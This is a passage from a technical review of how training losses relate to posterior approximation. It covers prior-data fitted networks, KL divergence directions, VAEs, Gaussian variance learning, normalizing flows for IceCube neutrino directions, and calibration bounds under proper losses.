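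The same approach can produce a weight posterior directly. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?*, trained transformers to take in a dataset and output a distribution over the parameters of a statistical model, such as a generalised linear regression, using those parameters as the labels. On real datasets, the transformers' samples were about as good as those from leading conventional methods, including Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which samples from a posterior by a long random walk.

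Prior-data fitted networks are now among the best methods for predicting one column of a table from the others. According to *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), the two leading families, TabPFN and TabICL, train on synthetic tables generated by random neural networks and simulated chains of cause and effect, and TabICL also uses tree-based rules. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) set a record on TabArena, a standard benchmark for tabular prediction.

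Not every model in these families trains on log loss. *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that for numerical labels, TabPFN divides the range into bins and trains on cross-entropy, so the KL argument applies to it. TabICL uses a different loss to predict quantiles of the same predictive distribution, and its training doesn't minimise a KL divergence.

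#### How close do they get?

Nobody can compute the exact posterior predictive distribution for the large synthetic priors in current use, so Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues built a prior for which a good approximation is possible (*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, 2026). They kept realistic synthetic input columns but generated the labels with a small random neural network, then trained a prior-data fitted network on the resulting data. For comparison, they ran 24 MCMC chains on each task.

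The network nearly matched the MCMC reference, which had a slightly lower log loss. Most of the gap came from dataset sizes that were rare in pretraining. *Universal priors* (2026) found similarly close agreement on a different statistical problem, made simple enough to have an exact Bayesian answer.

A prior-data fitted network averages over the processes that could have generated the user's data, but not over possible values of its own weights, because pretraining gives each weight a single value. Designers can generate as much synthetic data as they like, which might make uncertainty about the weights too small to matter. Hülskamp and colleagues tested this by training several networks on separate synthetic data and comparing their predictions on real tables.

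The error due to limited pretraining data fell roughly in proportion to the number of synthetic datasets, as theory predicts. But beyond about 10,000 datasets, the share of predictions on which two TabICL networks chose different classes fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%. Making the network six times larger reduced this share from 7.5% to 5.9%.

Hülskamp and colleagues think the remaining disagreement is mostly on inputs that are rare under the prior. Richard and Lippmann's small classifiers had the same weakness in 1991, because rare cases barely affect the average loss.

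Ensembles removed part of this error. Their log scores were 1.7% to 3.1% better than those of their average member on datasets within the pretraining size range. An ensemble of eight full-size networks beat its average member on all 51 benchmark datasets. Sampling weights around each member's minimum added at most another 0.42%. For these networks, most of the benefit comes from separate training runs, and sampling around one minimum, as in the gradient-descent method, provides little of it.

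The other limit is the prior. Even a perfect prior-data fitted network gives the right answer only for tables drawn from its designer's synthetic prior, and real tables are not drawn from it. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), which applies TabPFN to scientific simulators, warns that TabPFN's behaviour depends on how well the simulator matches the pretraining prior.

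### Forward and reverse divergence

The information researchers have limits which direction of the KL divergence they can use. With labelled data, they have the samples that the forward divergence needs. With network weights, they have no samples of correct weights, but they know the posterior up to a constant, as prior times likelihood. The reverse divergence suits this case because they can estimate it by drawing samples from the approximation and evaluating that formula at each one. Mandt and colleagues minimise it to find their learning rate.

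Both divergences are zero at the true distribution, so the choice between them matters only when the approximating family is too simple to contain it. Suppose the true posterior for some input has two equally likely Gaussian peaks of width 0.1, at −1 and +1. Bishop's robot arm, which can reach the same point in two positions, poses this kind of problem. Suppose also that the network can output only a single Gaussian, with mean m and variance v.

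The forward divergence equals a constant plus the expected log loss:

½ ln(2πv) + E_p[ (z − m)² ] / (2v)

The best Gaussian has m and v equal to the mean and variance of the true posterior. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1² + 0.1² = 1.01, so the width is 1.005. The Gaussian is therefore centred in the gap between the peaks, where the label almost never is.

The reverse divergence averages over the Gaussian's samples, and it becomes very large if many of them land in the gap. The best fit therefore covers one peak, say N(1, 0.01). The true density there is half the Gaussian's, so the divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The other peak has no effect, because the Gaussian practically never produces a sample there.

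| Output | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) | Truth in 50% region | Truth in 68% region | Truth in 95% region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1.01), best forward | 1.6 | 18.2 | under 0.1% | 52% | 100% |
| N(1, 0.01), best reverse | 99.3 | 0.69 | 25% | 34% | 47.5% |

Missing a peak adds a penalty of 99 nats under the forward divergence, so training on labels produces wide distributions in such cases. The forward divergence is the safe choice at the 95% level, where the region includes both peaks, but not at lower levels. The 68% region ends almost exactly at the two peaks and cuts each in half, and the 50% region lies almost entirely in the gap between them. An astronomer who pointed a telescope at the equivalent 50% region of sky would nearly always miss the source. With either divergence, the remedy is a family of distributions that can represent two peaks.

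### From the joint divergence to the autoencoder

A variational autoencoder has two networks. The encoder turns an input x into a distribution q_φ(u|x) over latent variables u, which are hidden quantities that summarise the input. The decoder turns latent variables into a distribution over inputs, p_θ(x|u). Glüsenkamp suggests thinking of latent variables as labels that the simulation did not record, such as the position where a particle hit the ice. There are then no samples of u to learn from, and no formula for its posterior.

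His derivation starts from the same place as the supervised one.

1. The joint divergence splits into a latent term and an input term, as before:

   D( p(x, u) ‖ q(x) q_φ(u|x) ) = E_p(x) [ D( p(u|x) ‖ q_φ(u|x) ) ] + D( p(x) ‖ q(x) )

   The input term again doesn't involve the encoder. But the latent term averages over p(u|x), and the dataset contains no samples from it.

2. Glüsenkamp replaces the forward divergence in the latent term with the reverse one, D( q_φ(u|x) ‖ p(u|x) ). The samples of u now come from the encoder, which can produce as many as needed. The minimum is in the same place as long as the encoder's family is flexible enough.

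3. Since p(u|x) = p(x, u)/p(x), the new term equals

   E_p(x) E_q [ log q_φ(u|x) − log p(x, u) ] + E_p(x) [ log p(x) ]

   Only log q_φ(u|x) can be computed here. Minimising it alone would make the encoder's distribution spread out without limit.

4. The decoder supplies a substitute for the unknown p(x, u). Together with a simple prior p(u), usually N(0, 1), it defines a model of inputs and latent variables, p_θ(x, u) = p_θ(x|u) p(u). Adding and subtracting the logarithm of this model gives

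   E_p(x) [ D( q_φ(u|x) ‖ p(u|x) ) ] = E_p(x) [ log p(x) ] − E_p(x) [ ELBO(x) ] + R

The middle term contains the evidence lower bound, the quantity that variational autoencoders maximise:

ELBO(x) = E_q [ log p_θ(x|u) ] − D( q_φ(u|x) ‖ p(u) )

The first part of the evidence lower bound is high when the decoder can reconstruct the input from the latent variables. The second part keeps the encoder's output close to the prior. It is called a lower bound because it is never higher than log p_θ(x), the logarithm of the model's evidence.

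The remaining term is the residual:

R = E_p(x) E_q [ log ( p_θ(x, u) / p(x, u) ) ]

R compares the decoder's model with the true joint distribution. R can't be computed, so training leaves it out. The supervised derivation also left out terms, but those were constant with respect to the weights, while R depends on the weights of both networks. At the maximum of the evidence lower bound, R equals the average reverse divergence between the encoder's output and the true posterior, which can be well above zero.

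In the toy problem, suppose we have the readings x but not the true values z, so we can learn only that x follows N(0, 2). At least three autoencoders fit these readings perfectly and reach the highest possible evidence lower bound, which averages −1.77 nats. The table compares their latent variable with the true value z. The last column gives the log loss each encoder would have on labelled pairs.

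| Decoder | Encoder | R (nats) | Log loss on labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(u, 1) | N(x/2, 1/2) | 0 | 1.07 |
| N(−u, 1), sign reversed | N(−x/2, 1/2) | 2.00 | 3.07 |
| N(0, 2), ignores u | N(0, 1) | 0.65 | 1.42 |

Unlabelled training can't distinguish between the three solutions. The reversed one is harmless if the aim is only to compress the readings or generate new ones, since u still carries all the information about z, but it is badly wrong as a posterior for z. The solution that ignores u can also generate new readings, but its latent variable carries no information about x or z, so it can't compress the readings or help to infer the true value. Researchers often add constraints to the loss to avoid such solutions, for example by requiring the latent variables to carry information about the input. Glüsenkamp sees his derivation as justifying this practice, because a good constraint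 can lower R where the evidence lower bound can't. He also notes that R is meaningful only after allowing for harmless changes of the latent variables, such as the reversed sign.

The usual derivation of the evidence lower bound starts from the decoder's model and doesn't involve a true joint distribution. Glüsenkamp complains that papers often write the model and the truth with the same symbol, which makes it look as if the encoder approximates the true posterior. He argues that training instead makes the encoder and decoder agree with each other. The criticism seems fair when someone wants to interpret the latent variables as physical quantities. The problem doesn't arise with labels, because even a few hundred labelled pairs would distinguish the three encoders in the table.

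## What squared error, Gaussians and normalizing flows assume

When labels are numerical, a network's approximating family (the set of distributions it can output) may consist of one fixed shape that can only shift along the number line. Anyone who trains with squared error uses such a family, usually without writing down a distribution.

### Squared error as a log loss

Suppose a network outputs one number, m(x), and we treat it as the centre of a Gaussian with a standard deviation, or width, of 1. The log loss for a label z is then

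−log q_φ(z|x) = ½ (z − m(x))² + ½ log 2π

The log loss of a Gaussian of width 1, averaged over the training set, is half the mean squared error plus a constant of 0.919. Both losses are lowest at the same weights, so training on squared error is equivalent to training on this log loss.

The centre that training finds is right even if the true posterior isn't Gaussian. For any one input,

E[ (z − m)² | x ] = ( m − E[z|x] )² + Var(z|x)

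Training can't change the variance, so the best m is the posterior mean. But the mean can be unhelpful. For the two-peaked posterior in the previous section, it falls in the gap between the peaks.

The width has no such justification, because training never adjusts it. In the toy problem, the exact posterior is N(x/2, 1/2), which has a standard deviation of 0.71. A perfect squared-error network outputs x/2, and its implied 68% region is x/2 ± 1. This region extends 1.41 true standard deviations on each side, so it contains the label 84% of the time.

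Switching from centimetres to millimetres, for example, multiplies the scales of the label and the noise by 10. The best centre is still half the reading, and the network is as accurate as before. But the posterior's width is now 7.1, so a region of ±1 contains the label only 11% of the time.

| Scale of label and noise | Posterior width | Truth inside the implied 68% region | Log loss above the minimum (nats) |
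|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.71 | 84% | 0.10 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 7.1 | 11% | 22.5 |
| Divided by 10 | 0.071 | 100% | 2.2 |

The same network on the same problem can therefore look conservative or badly overconfident, depending on the units.

### Does anyone take the width literally?

Hardly anyone who trains on squared error would defend a region of ±1. They would say that they wanted a good central estimate and got one. The mathematics is on their side, because with any fixed width s the average log loss is

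MSE / (2s²) + ½ log(2πs²)

where MSE is the mean squared error. Changing s rescales the first term and shifts the second, but the best weights stay the same. A width of 1 is only the simplest choice. Glüsenkamp calls the standard-width Gaussian a very bad approximation in most cases. That is true of the distribution, but it's a weak criticism of people who never use it.

The width s matters once the loss has a second term. With weight decay, a larger s gives the data less influence relative to the penalty on the weights. In a variational autoencoder whose decoder trains on squared error, s sets the balance between reconstructing the input and keeping the encoder's distribution close to the prior. In both cases, someone who tunes the strength of the second term is also choosing a width.

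If users want an uncertainty from a squared-error network, the usual method is to estimate one width from its errors on M held-out examples:

ŝ² = (1/M) Σ (zᵢ − m(xᵢ))²

This is the width with the lowest log loss on those examples. The examples have to be held out because a network that has partly memorised its training labels makes smaller errors on them than on new data. In the toy problem, ŝ² is about 1/2 in the original units and 50 in the larger ones, and the region covers 68% in both, so estimating this one extra number removes the dependence on units.

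One width is enough in the toy problem only because every reading is equally informative. Suppose instead that half of all events leave a clear signal, with a posterior width of 0.5, and half leave a faint one, with a width of 2. The pooled estimate of the width is 1.46. A region with that half-width contains the truth for 99.6% of the clear events but only 53% of the faint ones. Shrinking the half-width to 1.05 makes the overall coverage 68%, but coverage is still 96% for clear events and only 40% for faint ones. The best single width gives a log loss 0.38 nats higher than the two correct widths. IceCube's error regions vary far more than this, so a single width would be useless for its alerts.

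### Learning a width for each input

In 1994, Nix and Weigend proposed giving the network a second output, the variance v(x), and training both outputs on the Gaussian log loss:

½ log v(x) + (z − m(x))² / (2v(x))

The first term penalises wide distributions, and the second penalises errors that are large compared with the predicted width. For a given input, the v that minimises the expected loss is the average squared distance of the labels from m. This loss became the standard way to model heteroscedastic noise, which is noise whose variance depends on the input.

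The loss has the right minimum, but gradient descent may not get there. Its gradients for one example are

with respect to m: (m − z) / v

with respect to v: ( v − (z − m)² ) / (2v²)

The error in the predicted mean is divided by the predicted variance. Where the network fits badly, it learns a large variance, which weakens the training signal that would improve the fit.

*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this on a very easy problem. The labels followed a sine curve of height 0.4, with noise of width 0.01. A network trained on squared error fitted the curve in 100,000 updates, but the same network trained on the Gaussian log loss still fitted it poorly after 10 million.

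The network began by finding roughly the best straight line, with a variance that matched the errors around it. That state is fairly stable, because the errors above and below the line cancel. Then the network began to fit the curve at one end, where the variance shrank quickly. An example there might have an error of 0.01, and one in an unfitted stretch an error of 0.4. If the variances match the squared errors, the gradients on m have sizes of 100 and 2.5, so the well-fitted example has 40 times the influence of the other, the reverse of the ratio under squared error.

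A network's posterior regions can therefore be wide because it stopped learning, even though the data would support narrow ones. Seitzer and colleagues saw this in a simulated task in which a network predicts how an object will slide. Trained with the log loss, the network stopped fitting a fraction of the examples and assigned them high uncertainty. These were the most important examples, in which the object was involved in a nontrivial physical interaction.

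#### Remedies

Seitzer and colleagues multiply each example's loss by v^β, and treat this factor as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient on the centre becomes

(m − z) / v^(1−β)

With β = 0 the weighted loss is the ordinary log loss, and with β = 1 the centre trains exactly as it does under squared error. They recommend β = 0.5, which would give the two examples on the sine curve equal influence. The weighted loss is no longer an average KL divergence, so they advise judging the model by the ordinary log loss.

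On a simulated robot-arm task, β = 0.5 reduced the typical error from 0.00163 to 0.00096, slightly below the 0.00103 from training with plain squared error. It also raised the average log-probability of the test labels from 18.7 to 24.7. Another method, which replaced the Gaussian with a heavier-tailed Student's t-distribution, raised the log-probability to 30.4 but had a typical error of 0.00117.

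Learning the width of the predicted Gaussian can also make its centre less accurate. Squared error had the best accuracy, or was statistically tied for it, on all 12 standard regression datasets tested. The same was true of the ordinary Gaussian log loss on five datasets and of the β = 0.5 version on seven.

*CAAL* (2026), which applies learned variances to atmospheric data, lists other remedies, including heavy-tailed distributions, priors on the variance, and blocking the variance's gradients so that they can't disturb the centre. Another is to have the network output the Gaussian's natural parameters,

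η₁ = m/v and η₂ = −1/(2v)

instead of m and v. Differentiating the log loss with respect to η₁ gives m − z, without any division by the variance. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025), this version needs more training steps but is much more stable. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) reports a drawback. There, a learned variance gave better results than squared error, but switching to natural parameters reduced accuracy when the data contained no noise.

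#### Where this stands in 2026

Researchers still disagree about how much the gradient problem matters. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) derives the same suppression for datasets in which some label values are rare, and treats it as a reason to train the centre and the variance separately. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) suggests that the suppression may explain why some training runs on medium-sized datasets fail while others that differ only in random seed succeed.

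Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, mostly didn't see the problem. In their experiments, many existing methods did well if trained until the centre converged. Their networks were large enough to fit every training label exactly, which may explain the difference, since Seitzer and colleagues also found that larger networks got closer to the sine curve.

Networks of that size have the opposite problem. Once the network reproduces the training labels, the errors are almost zero and the gradient on the variance v reduces to 1/(2v). This gradient is always positive, so training keeps lowering v, and lowers it faster as it shrinks. Jordahn and colleagues found that the predicted variances fell to nearly zero and were extremely poor on new data unless rescaled on held-out examples.

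Their own method replaces the single held-out width with one that varies with the input. They train the network on squared error, freeze it, and then fit a small variance model to its errors on held-out data. The variance model needs access to the network's intermediate layers, because the final layer may have discarded information about the variance. For example, if one input variable determines the average label and another determines only the noise, a network trained to predict the average can discard the second variable without making its predictions worse.

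On QM9, a standard dataset of small molecules, this gave a log loss of −3.46 for one of the energies, against −2.93 for a network that learned both outputs together. (Log loss can be negative for continuous labels because a probability density can exceed 1.) It did worse on polarizability, at −1.04 against −1.36. Variances learned on the training data alone therefore seem unreliable in large networks, whichever loss produced them.

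### How a normalizing flow works

A network with a perfectly learned width still outputs a symmetric bell curve. Normalizing flows remove that restriction. They start with a random number s from a simple base distribution p₀, usually N(0, 1), and pass it through an invertible, differentiable map:

z = f(s)

The map stretches some parts of the number line and squeezes others. Probability is conserved, so where the map stretches a short interval to three times its length, the density falls to a third. In logarithms, the density of z is

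log q(z) = log p₀(s) − log |f′(s)|, with s = f⁻¹(z)

With several labels, the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives replaces f′(s), because it measures how much the map stretches volumes.

The simplest useful map shifts and scales:

f(s) = m + σs

Its inverse is s = (z − m)/σ and its derivative is σ, so

log q(z) = −½ log 2π − (z − m)²/(2σ²) − log σ

This is the log-density of a Gaussian with centre m and width σ, so a Gaussian is an affine flow. The log σ term, which penalises wide distributions in Nix and Weigend's loss, is the flow's correction for stretching. Fixing σ at 1 reduces the loss to squared error, so Glüsenkamp places squared error at the bottom of a hierarchy of flows.

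A curved map, such as f(s) = exp(m + σs), gives other shapes. This one produces only positive numbers, so it suits a quantity such as energy. With σ = ln 2, the central 68% of the distribution runs from half the median to twice the median, and the upper tail is longer than the lower one. Training with squared error on the logarithm of the energy amounts to using this flow with σ fixed at 1. Taking the logarithm of a label therefore changes the approximating family, perhaps unintentionally, and also changes the best single answer. For the distribution with σ = ln 2, a network trained on the energy itself would output the mean, which is 1.27 times the median, while one trained on log energy would output the logarithm of the median.

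Flexible flows chain many simple maps, and the logarithms of their stretch factors add up. A map that strongly stretches the middle of the bell curve leaves hardly any density there, which produces two peaks. A flow could represent both positions of Bishop's robot arm this way.

#### Predicting the map from the input

So far the flow has described a single distribution. To give each input its own posterior, the network has to make the flow's map depend on the input. Glüsenkamp does this in two stages. An encoder compresses the input into a list of numbers, and a second, smaller network turns that list into the flow's parameters. The parameters of an affine flow are m and σ, while a flexible flow may have hundreds.

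A training step for one labelled pair goes as follows:

1. The network reads x and outputs the flow's parameters.
2. The inverse map takes the true label z back to its base value s.
3. The loss is −log p₀(s) + log |f′(s)|.
4. Gradient descent changes the network's weights φ to lower the loss.

For a reading of x = 2 in the toy problem, a perfect network outputs m = 1 and σ = 0.71. If the true label is 1.7, the base value is 0.99 and the loss is 1.41 − 0.35 = 1.06 nats.

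After training, the weights are fixed, but the flow's parameters vary with the input. Users can draw any number of posterior samples by running base values forward through the map, or compute the density at any label by running the label backward through it. Coverage is also easy to compute from the base values.

### Three families on a simulated detector

How much does the extra flexibility help? Glüsenkamp's simulated two-dimensional detector allows a direct comparison, because its true posterior is known. Each simulated neutrino produces a flash of light at an unknown position. A sensor j detects a random number of photons kⱼ, with an average λⱼ that falls off with distance, and each photon has a random arrival time tᵢ. The likelihood of a position z is

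Πⱼ Poisson(kⱼ; λⱼ(z)) · Πᵢ pⱼ(tᵢ|z)

where the second product runs over the photons in sensor j. With a flat prior, normalising this likelihood over all positions gives the exact posterior.

Glüsenkamp compared three output families:

- a Gaussianization flow, which alternates rotations with curved one-dimensional maps and can take very varied shapes
- an affine flow with one learned width, which gives a circular Gaussian
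- squared error, a circular Gaussian of width 1

He ran the comparison on two detectors, one with a single light sensor and one with 16.

With one sensor, the posteriors were far from Gaussian. A single sensor constrains the flash's distance more than its position, so widely separated positions can explain the same light. The Gaussianization flow matched these shapes closely, with a KL divergence from the true posterior near zero. The affine flow was clearly worse, and squared error was so much worse that Glüsenkamp left it off the plot.

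With 16 sensors, the differences were small, and even squared error had a KL divergence only a little above that of the two flows. Glüsenkamp points out that squared error did well by luck, because the true posteriors happened to be about one unit wide. As in the toy problem, a different unit of length would have spoiled the result.

The comparison somewhat overstates the case for flexible flows. A Gaussian with separate widths along two axes could have represented elongated posteriors, so part of the affine flow's disadvantage may come from its restriction to circular Gaussians. But no Gaussian could represent a curved or ring-shaped posterior.

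#### Why more light makes the posterior Gaussian

Each detected photon adds a term to the log-likelihood. Near the peak, with n photons and a distance δ from the peak, the sum behaves like

log p(z|x) ≈ constant − n a δ²/2 + n b δ³/6

where a and b are the average curvature and skew that one photon contributes. The quadratic term alone would make a Gaussian of width 1/√(na). At that distance from the peak, the cubic term has a size of b/(6 a^(3/2) √n). It shrinks as photons accumulate, so a hundred times more light makes the distortion ten times smaller. The general result is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which says that posteriors approach a Gaussian as data accumulate.

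The theorem requires data that can single out one answer. If one sensor can't distinguish two positions, more photons will only sharpen two peaks in the posterior. The 16 sensors helped by collecting more light and by viewing each flash from different places.

IceCube's real posteriors follow the same pattern. According to Abbasi and colleagues, low-energy showers often light up sensors on only one of the detector's vertical cables, which leaves the compass direction ambiguous. Brighter showers reach several cables and usually have posteriors closer to a Gaussian. Some tracks are exceptions. One example track runs along a plane of cables and has a posterior with two peaks, and a faint muon travelling up beside a single cable has a ring-shaped one.

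#### The flow was not the bottleneck

The Gaussianization flow ended up slightly further from the truth with 16 sensors than with one, even though the 16-sensor posteriors were closer to Gaussian and should have been easier to fit. This fits Glüsenkamp's original diagnosis that the bottleneck was the encoder, which has to extract the position from a sequence of photon arrivals across 16 sensors. He has since acknowledged that the cause could instead be too little training data, or a combination of the two.

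His argument is indirect, since he kept the encoder the same size throughout and didn't test a better one. IceCube's later experiments compared encoders, and the results support his argument.

### A flow for directions on the sky

A direction is a point on a sphere, and ordinary flows don't fit there. If a network treats the two sky angles as plain numbers, 359° and 1° look far apart, and all the compass directions crowd together at the poles. IceCube's posteriors also range from a fraction of a degree across to most of the sky. Abbasi and colleagues designed a new flow to cope with both problems. It starts from a two-dimensional Gaussian, projects it onto the sphere, and then applies 15 blocks in a row. Each block has four steps:

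1. Unroll the sphere onto a cylinder, which preserves areas and so needs no correction to the density.
2. Bend the height and the angle on the cylinder with smooth invertible curves.
3. Zoom in on one end of the cylinder, so that the flow can describe very small regions.
4. Roll the cylinder back into a sphere and rotate it.

The second step uses splines, which are curves made of pieces joined end to end. Standard splines of this kind have jumps in their second derivative, which create unphysical creases in the probability map, so the team derived a smoother version. They also made the bending of the angle fade out towards the poles. For each event, a transformer, a network that lets every light sensor's data interact with every other's, predicts all of the flow's few hundred parameters.

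To draw a map of the sky, the software takes 10,000 samples from the flow, uses them to decide where the map needs fine pixels, and computes the exact density in each pixel. This takes seconds, and about the same time whether the region is tiny or covers the whole sky.

#### Comparison with a simpler distribution

If the curves in the second step do nothing, a single block gives the von Mises–Fisher distribution, the sphere's counterpart of a circular Gaussian. Its density for a direction n is

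q(n) = κ / (4π sinh κ) · exp(κ μ·n)

where μ is the central direction and κ controls the concentration. For small regions the width is about 1/√κ radians, so a width of one degree corresponds to a κ of about 3,300. A network that outputs this distribution can make its regions larger or smaller, but they are always circular.

The team trained 40 models on tracks and ranked them by their average log loss on test events. The two with a von Mises–Fisher output came 34th and 38th, while six with the full flow and otherwise the same listed settings came between 15th and 32nd. If the choice of distribution made no difference, the two von Mises–Fisher models would have a 1 in 28 chance of taking the bottom two places among these eight.

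That is moderate evidence that the flow helps. Ranks don't measure the size of the improvement, and the six similar models are spread over 18 places, so much of the variation must come from something other than the output distribution. The flow also has less to gain on tracks, because most of their posteriors are close to Gaussian. It would probably help more on showers, which often have irregular posteriors, but the team didn't train a von Mises–Fisher model on them.

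The encoder seems to matter more. The last-placed model had the full flow but an older encoder, a graph network that connects each sensor only to its nearest neighbours. Both von Mises–Fisher models, which had a transformer, did better. A model with the same graph encoder also came last of 21 for showers. The best models for both event types led mainly because of changes inside the transformer. This agrees with Glüsenkamp's diagnosis that a flexible output distribution helps little if the network can't extract the information from the input.

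#### Gains in resolution

The complete system estimates neutrino directions more precisely than IceCube's best conventional methods. Abbasi and colleagues used the peak of each posterior as the direction estimate and compared the median errors for events that deposited 100 TeV in the detector.

| Event type | Factor by which the median error fell at 100 TeV |
|---|---|
| Tracks that cross the whole detector | 1.3 |
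| Showers | 1.7 |
| Tracks that start inside the detector | 2.5 |

The paper's closing discussion gives 1.5 rather than 1.7 for showers. For tracks that start inside the detector, the factor exceeds 3 at energies above 1,000 TeV. The area a telescope must search grows with the square of the error, so reducing the error by a factor of 2.5 makes the area about six times smaller.

These gains come from the whole system, and the table doesn't show how much the flow contributed. They are gains in the accuracy of a single predicted direction, which a well-trained squared-error network might also improve. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the conventional method for tracks relies on an outdated model of the ice, and the one for showers ignores the brightest sensors, which matters above 100 TeV.

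The flow may also have caused the oversized regions for high-energy tracks, which the team attributes to the way the flow's parameters interact with a learning rate that stays fairly high to the end of training. Plausibly, the predicted centre keeps jittering during training, and the network learns a region wide enough to allow for it. Averaging the weights afterwards removes most of the jitter but not the extra width. If the jitter were as large as the true uncertainty, a nominal 68% region would contain the true direction about 90% of the time. For a shower, with a typical error of 5 to 10 degrees, the same jitter would make no visible difference.

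## When a minimised loss gives calibrated predictions

IceCube's flow can take almost any shape on the sky, and its loss is lowest when the output matches the true posterior, yet its regions for high-energy tracks came out too large. A common argument seems to rule this out: the log loss is lowest at the true posterior, which is calibrated, so a network trained on log loss is calibrated. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) found a version of this argument in the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular software library. According to the guide, logistic regression gives well calibrated predictions by default because it directly optimises log loss.

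The argument is supposed to work for any proper loss, which is a loss whose expected value is lowest at the true probabilities. The log loss is proper, and so is the Brier score, the squared error applied to class probabilities. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, accept the argument for a model at the minimum with unlimited data, but warn that real networks may not get there. The argument needs three conditions:

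- The approximating family has to contain the posterior or something close to it. The fixed-width Gaussian behind squared error usually doesn't.
- Training has to find weights close to the best ones. IceCube's oversized track regions may come from a failure here.
- The loss has to be low on new data as well as on the training set. For IceCube's high-energy showers, it probably wasn't.

### How much error a given loss allows

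Networks never meet these conditions perfectly, so it helps to know how much miscalibration a small shortfall allows. Suppose the expected log loss exceeds its minimum, H(z|x), by ε nats. Then, as shown earlier, ε is the average KL divergence D from the posterior to the network's output.

For a single input, the total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of labels. Pinsker's inequality limits it:

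TV ≤ √(D/2)

A credible region at level c holds a share c of the network's probability, so its share of the true probability differs from c by at most TV. Averaging over inputs gives

|coverage(c) − c| ≤ E_p(x) [ √(D/2) ] ≤ √(ε/2)

The last step holds because the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average. If the excess is 0.02 nats, the coverage error is at most 0.10, so a nominal 68% region could contain the label between 58% and 78% of the time.

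The limit is nearly tight. A model that gives heads a 60% chance on a fair coin has an excess loss of 0.0204 nats and is wrong by 0.10, and the limit is 0.101. For the toy problem the limit is looser:

| Output for reading x | Excess loss ε (nats) | Limit on the coverage error | Actual error of the 68% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(x/2, 1), from squared error | 0.097 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| N(x/2, 1/8), half the correct width | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
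| N(0, 1), the prior | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0 |

Because of the square root, the guarantee is useful only when the excess ε is very small. Guaranteeing coverage within one percentage point at every level requires an ε of at most 0.0002 nats.

It's hard to measure the loss that precisely. In the toy problem, the log loss of a perfect network varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.71 nats, so an average over 10,000 test pairs is uncertain by about 0.007 nats. A network whose expected loss is above the minimum by that amount could have a coverage error of 0.06. Counting how often the regions contain the label on the same 10,000 pairs measures the coverage to within about 0.005.

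A bigger obstacle is that ε is usually unknown, because it depends on the entropy of the true posterior, which is also unknown. For class labels the entropy can't be negative, so ε is at most the loss itself. A classifier with a loss of 0.02 nats on new data therefore has a coverage error of at most 0.10, whatever the posterior is. But on the blurry photographs described earlier, even a perfect network has a loss of 0.80 nats, and the limit calculated from that loss alone is 0.63, which is too loose to be useful. For continuous labels the entropy can be negative, so the loss alone doesn't put an upper limit on ε.

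Researchers could estimate the entropy if they had many labels for each input. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the usual calibration methods assume a single definite label per example. It also describes two datasets, CIFAR-10H and CIFAR-10S, that instead collect many annotators' labels for images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Researchers can use the disagreement among these labels to estimate how much of a classifier's loss is unavoidable.

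### Calibrated but far from the posterior

The prior in the table above has a substantial excess loss and no coverage error, so calibration is a weaker property than matching the posterior. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, use a standard formula that separates the two for classifiers:

expected log loss = calibration error + refinement error

The calibration error compares each output with the observed class frequencies among the inputs that get that output. It is the average KL divergence from those frequencies to the output. The refinement error is the average entropy of the label given the output. It is high if the network gives the same output to inputs that it should distinguish.

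Suppose half the photographs in a collection have a 90% chance of showing a cat and the other half have a 50% chance. The table compares three classifiers.

| Chance of "cat" for the two kinds of photograph | Calibration error | Refinement error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 0 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| 99% and 50% | 0.072 | 0.509 | 0.581 |
| 90% and 50%, the exact posterior | 0 | 0.509 | 0.509 |

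The classifier that always outputs 70% is perfectly calibrated. The one that outputs 99% and 50% is overconfident, but it has a lower log loss because it distinguishes the two kinds of photograph. If a model family contained only these two classifiers, minimising the log loss would select the miscalibrated one.

Błasiok and colleagues show that this happens with logistic regression, the method in the scikit-learn claim. In their example, half the data have label 0, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half have label 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of label 1 is therefore 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1.

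Logistic regression can output only a smooth S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + exp(−wx − b)). Log loss is lowest at b = 0 and w of about 1.45. Inputs that this curve gives a probability of 70% have label 1 only half the time, while those it gives 90% always have label 1. A constant output of 50% is also in the family and is perfectly calibrated, but its loss is 0.69 nats, compared with 0.42 for the miscalibrated curve and 0.35 for the true posterior. More data or longer training wouldn't fix the miscalibration, because the curve already has the lowest loss in its family.

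### The post-processing gap

The example also suggests a test for miscalibration. Replacing every output of the logistic curve between 19% and 81% with 50%, and moving the rest to 0 or 100%, would lower its loss without using x again. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a two-class model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such relabelling of its outputs lowers a strictly proper loss (one minimised only by the true probabilities). The best relabelling replaces each output with the true frequency of the class among the inputs that get that output, which lowers the loss unless the outputs already equal those frequencies, as they do in a calibrated model.

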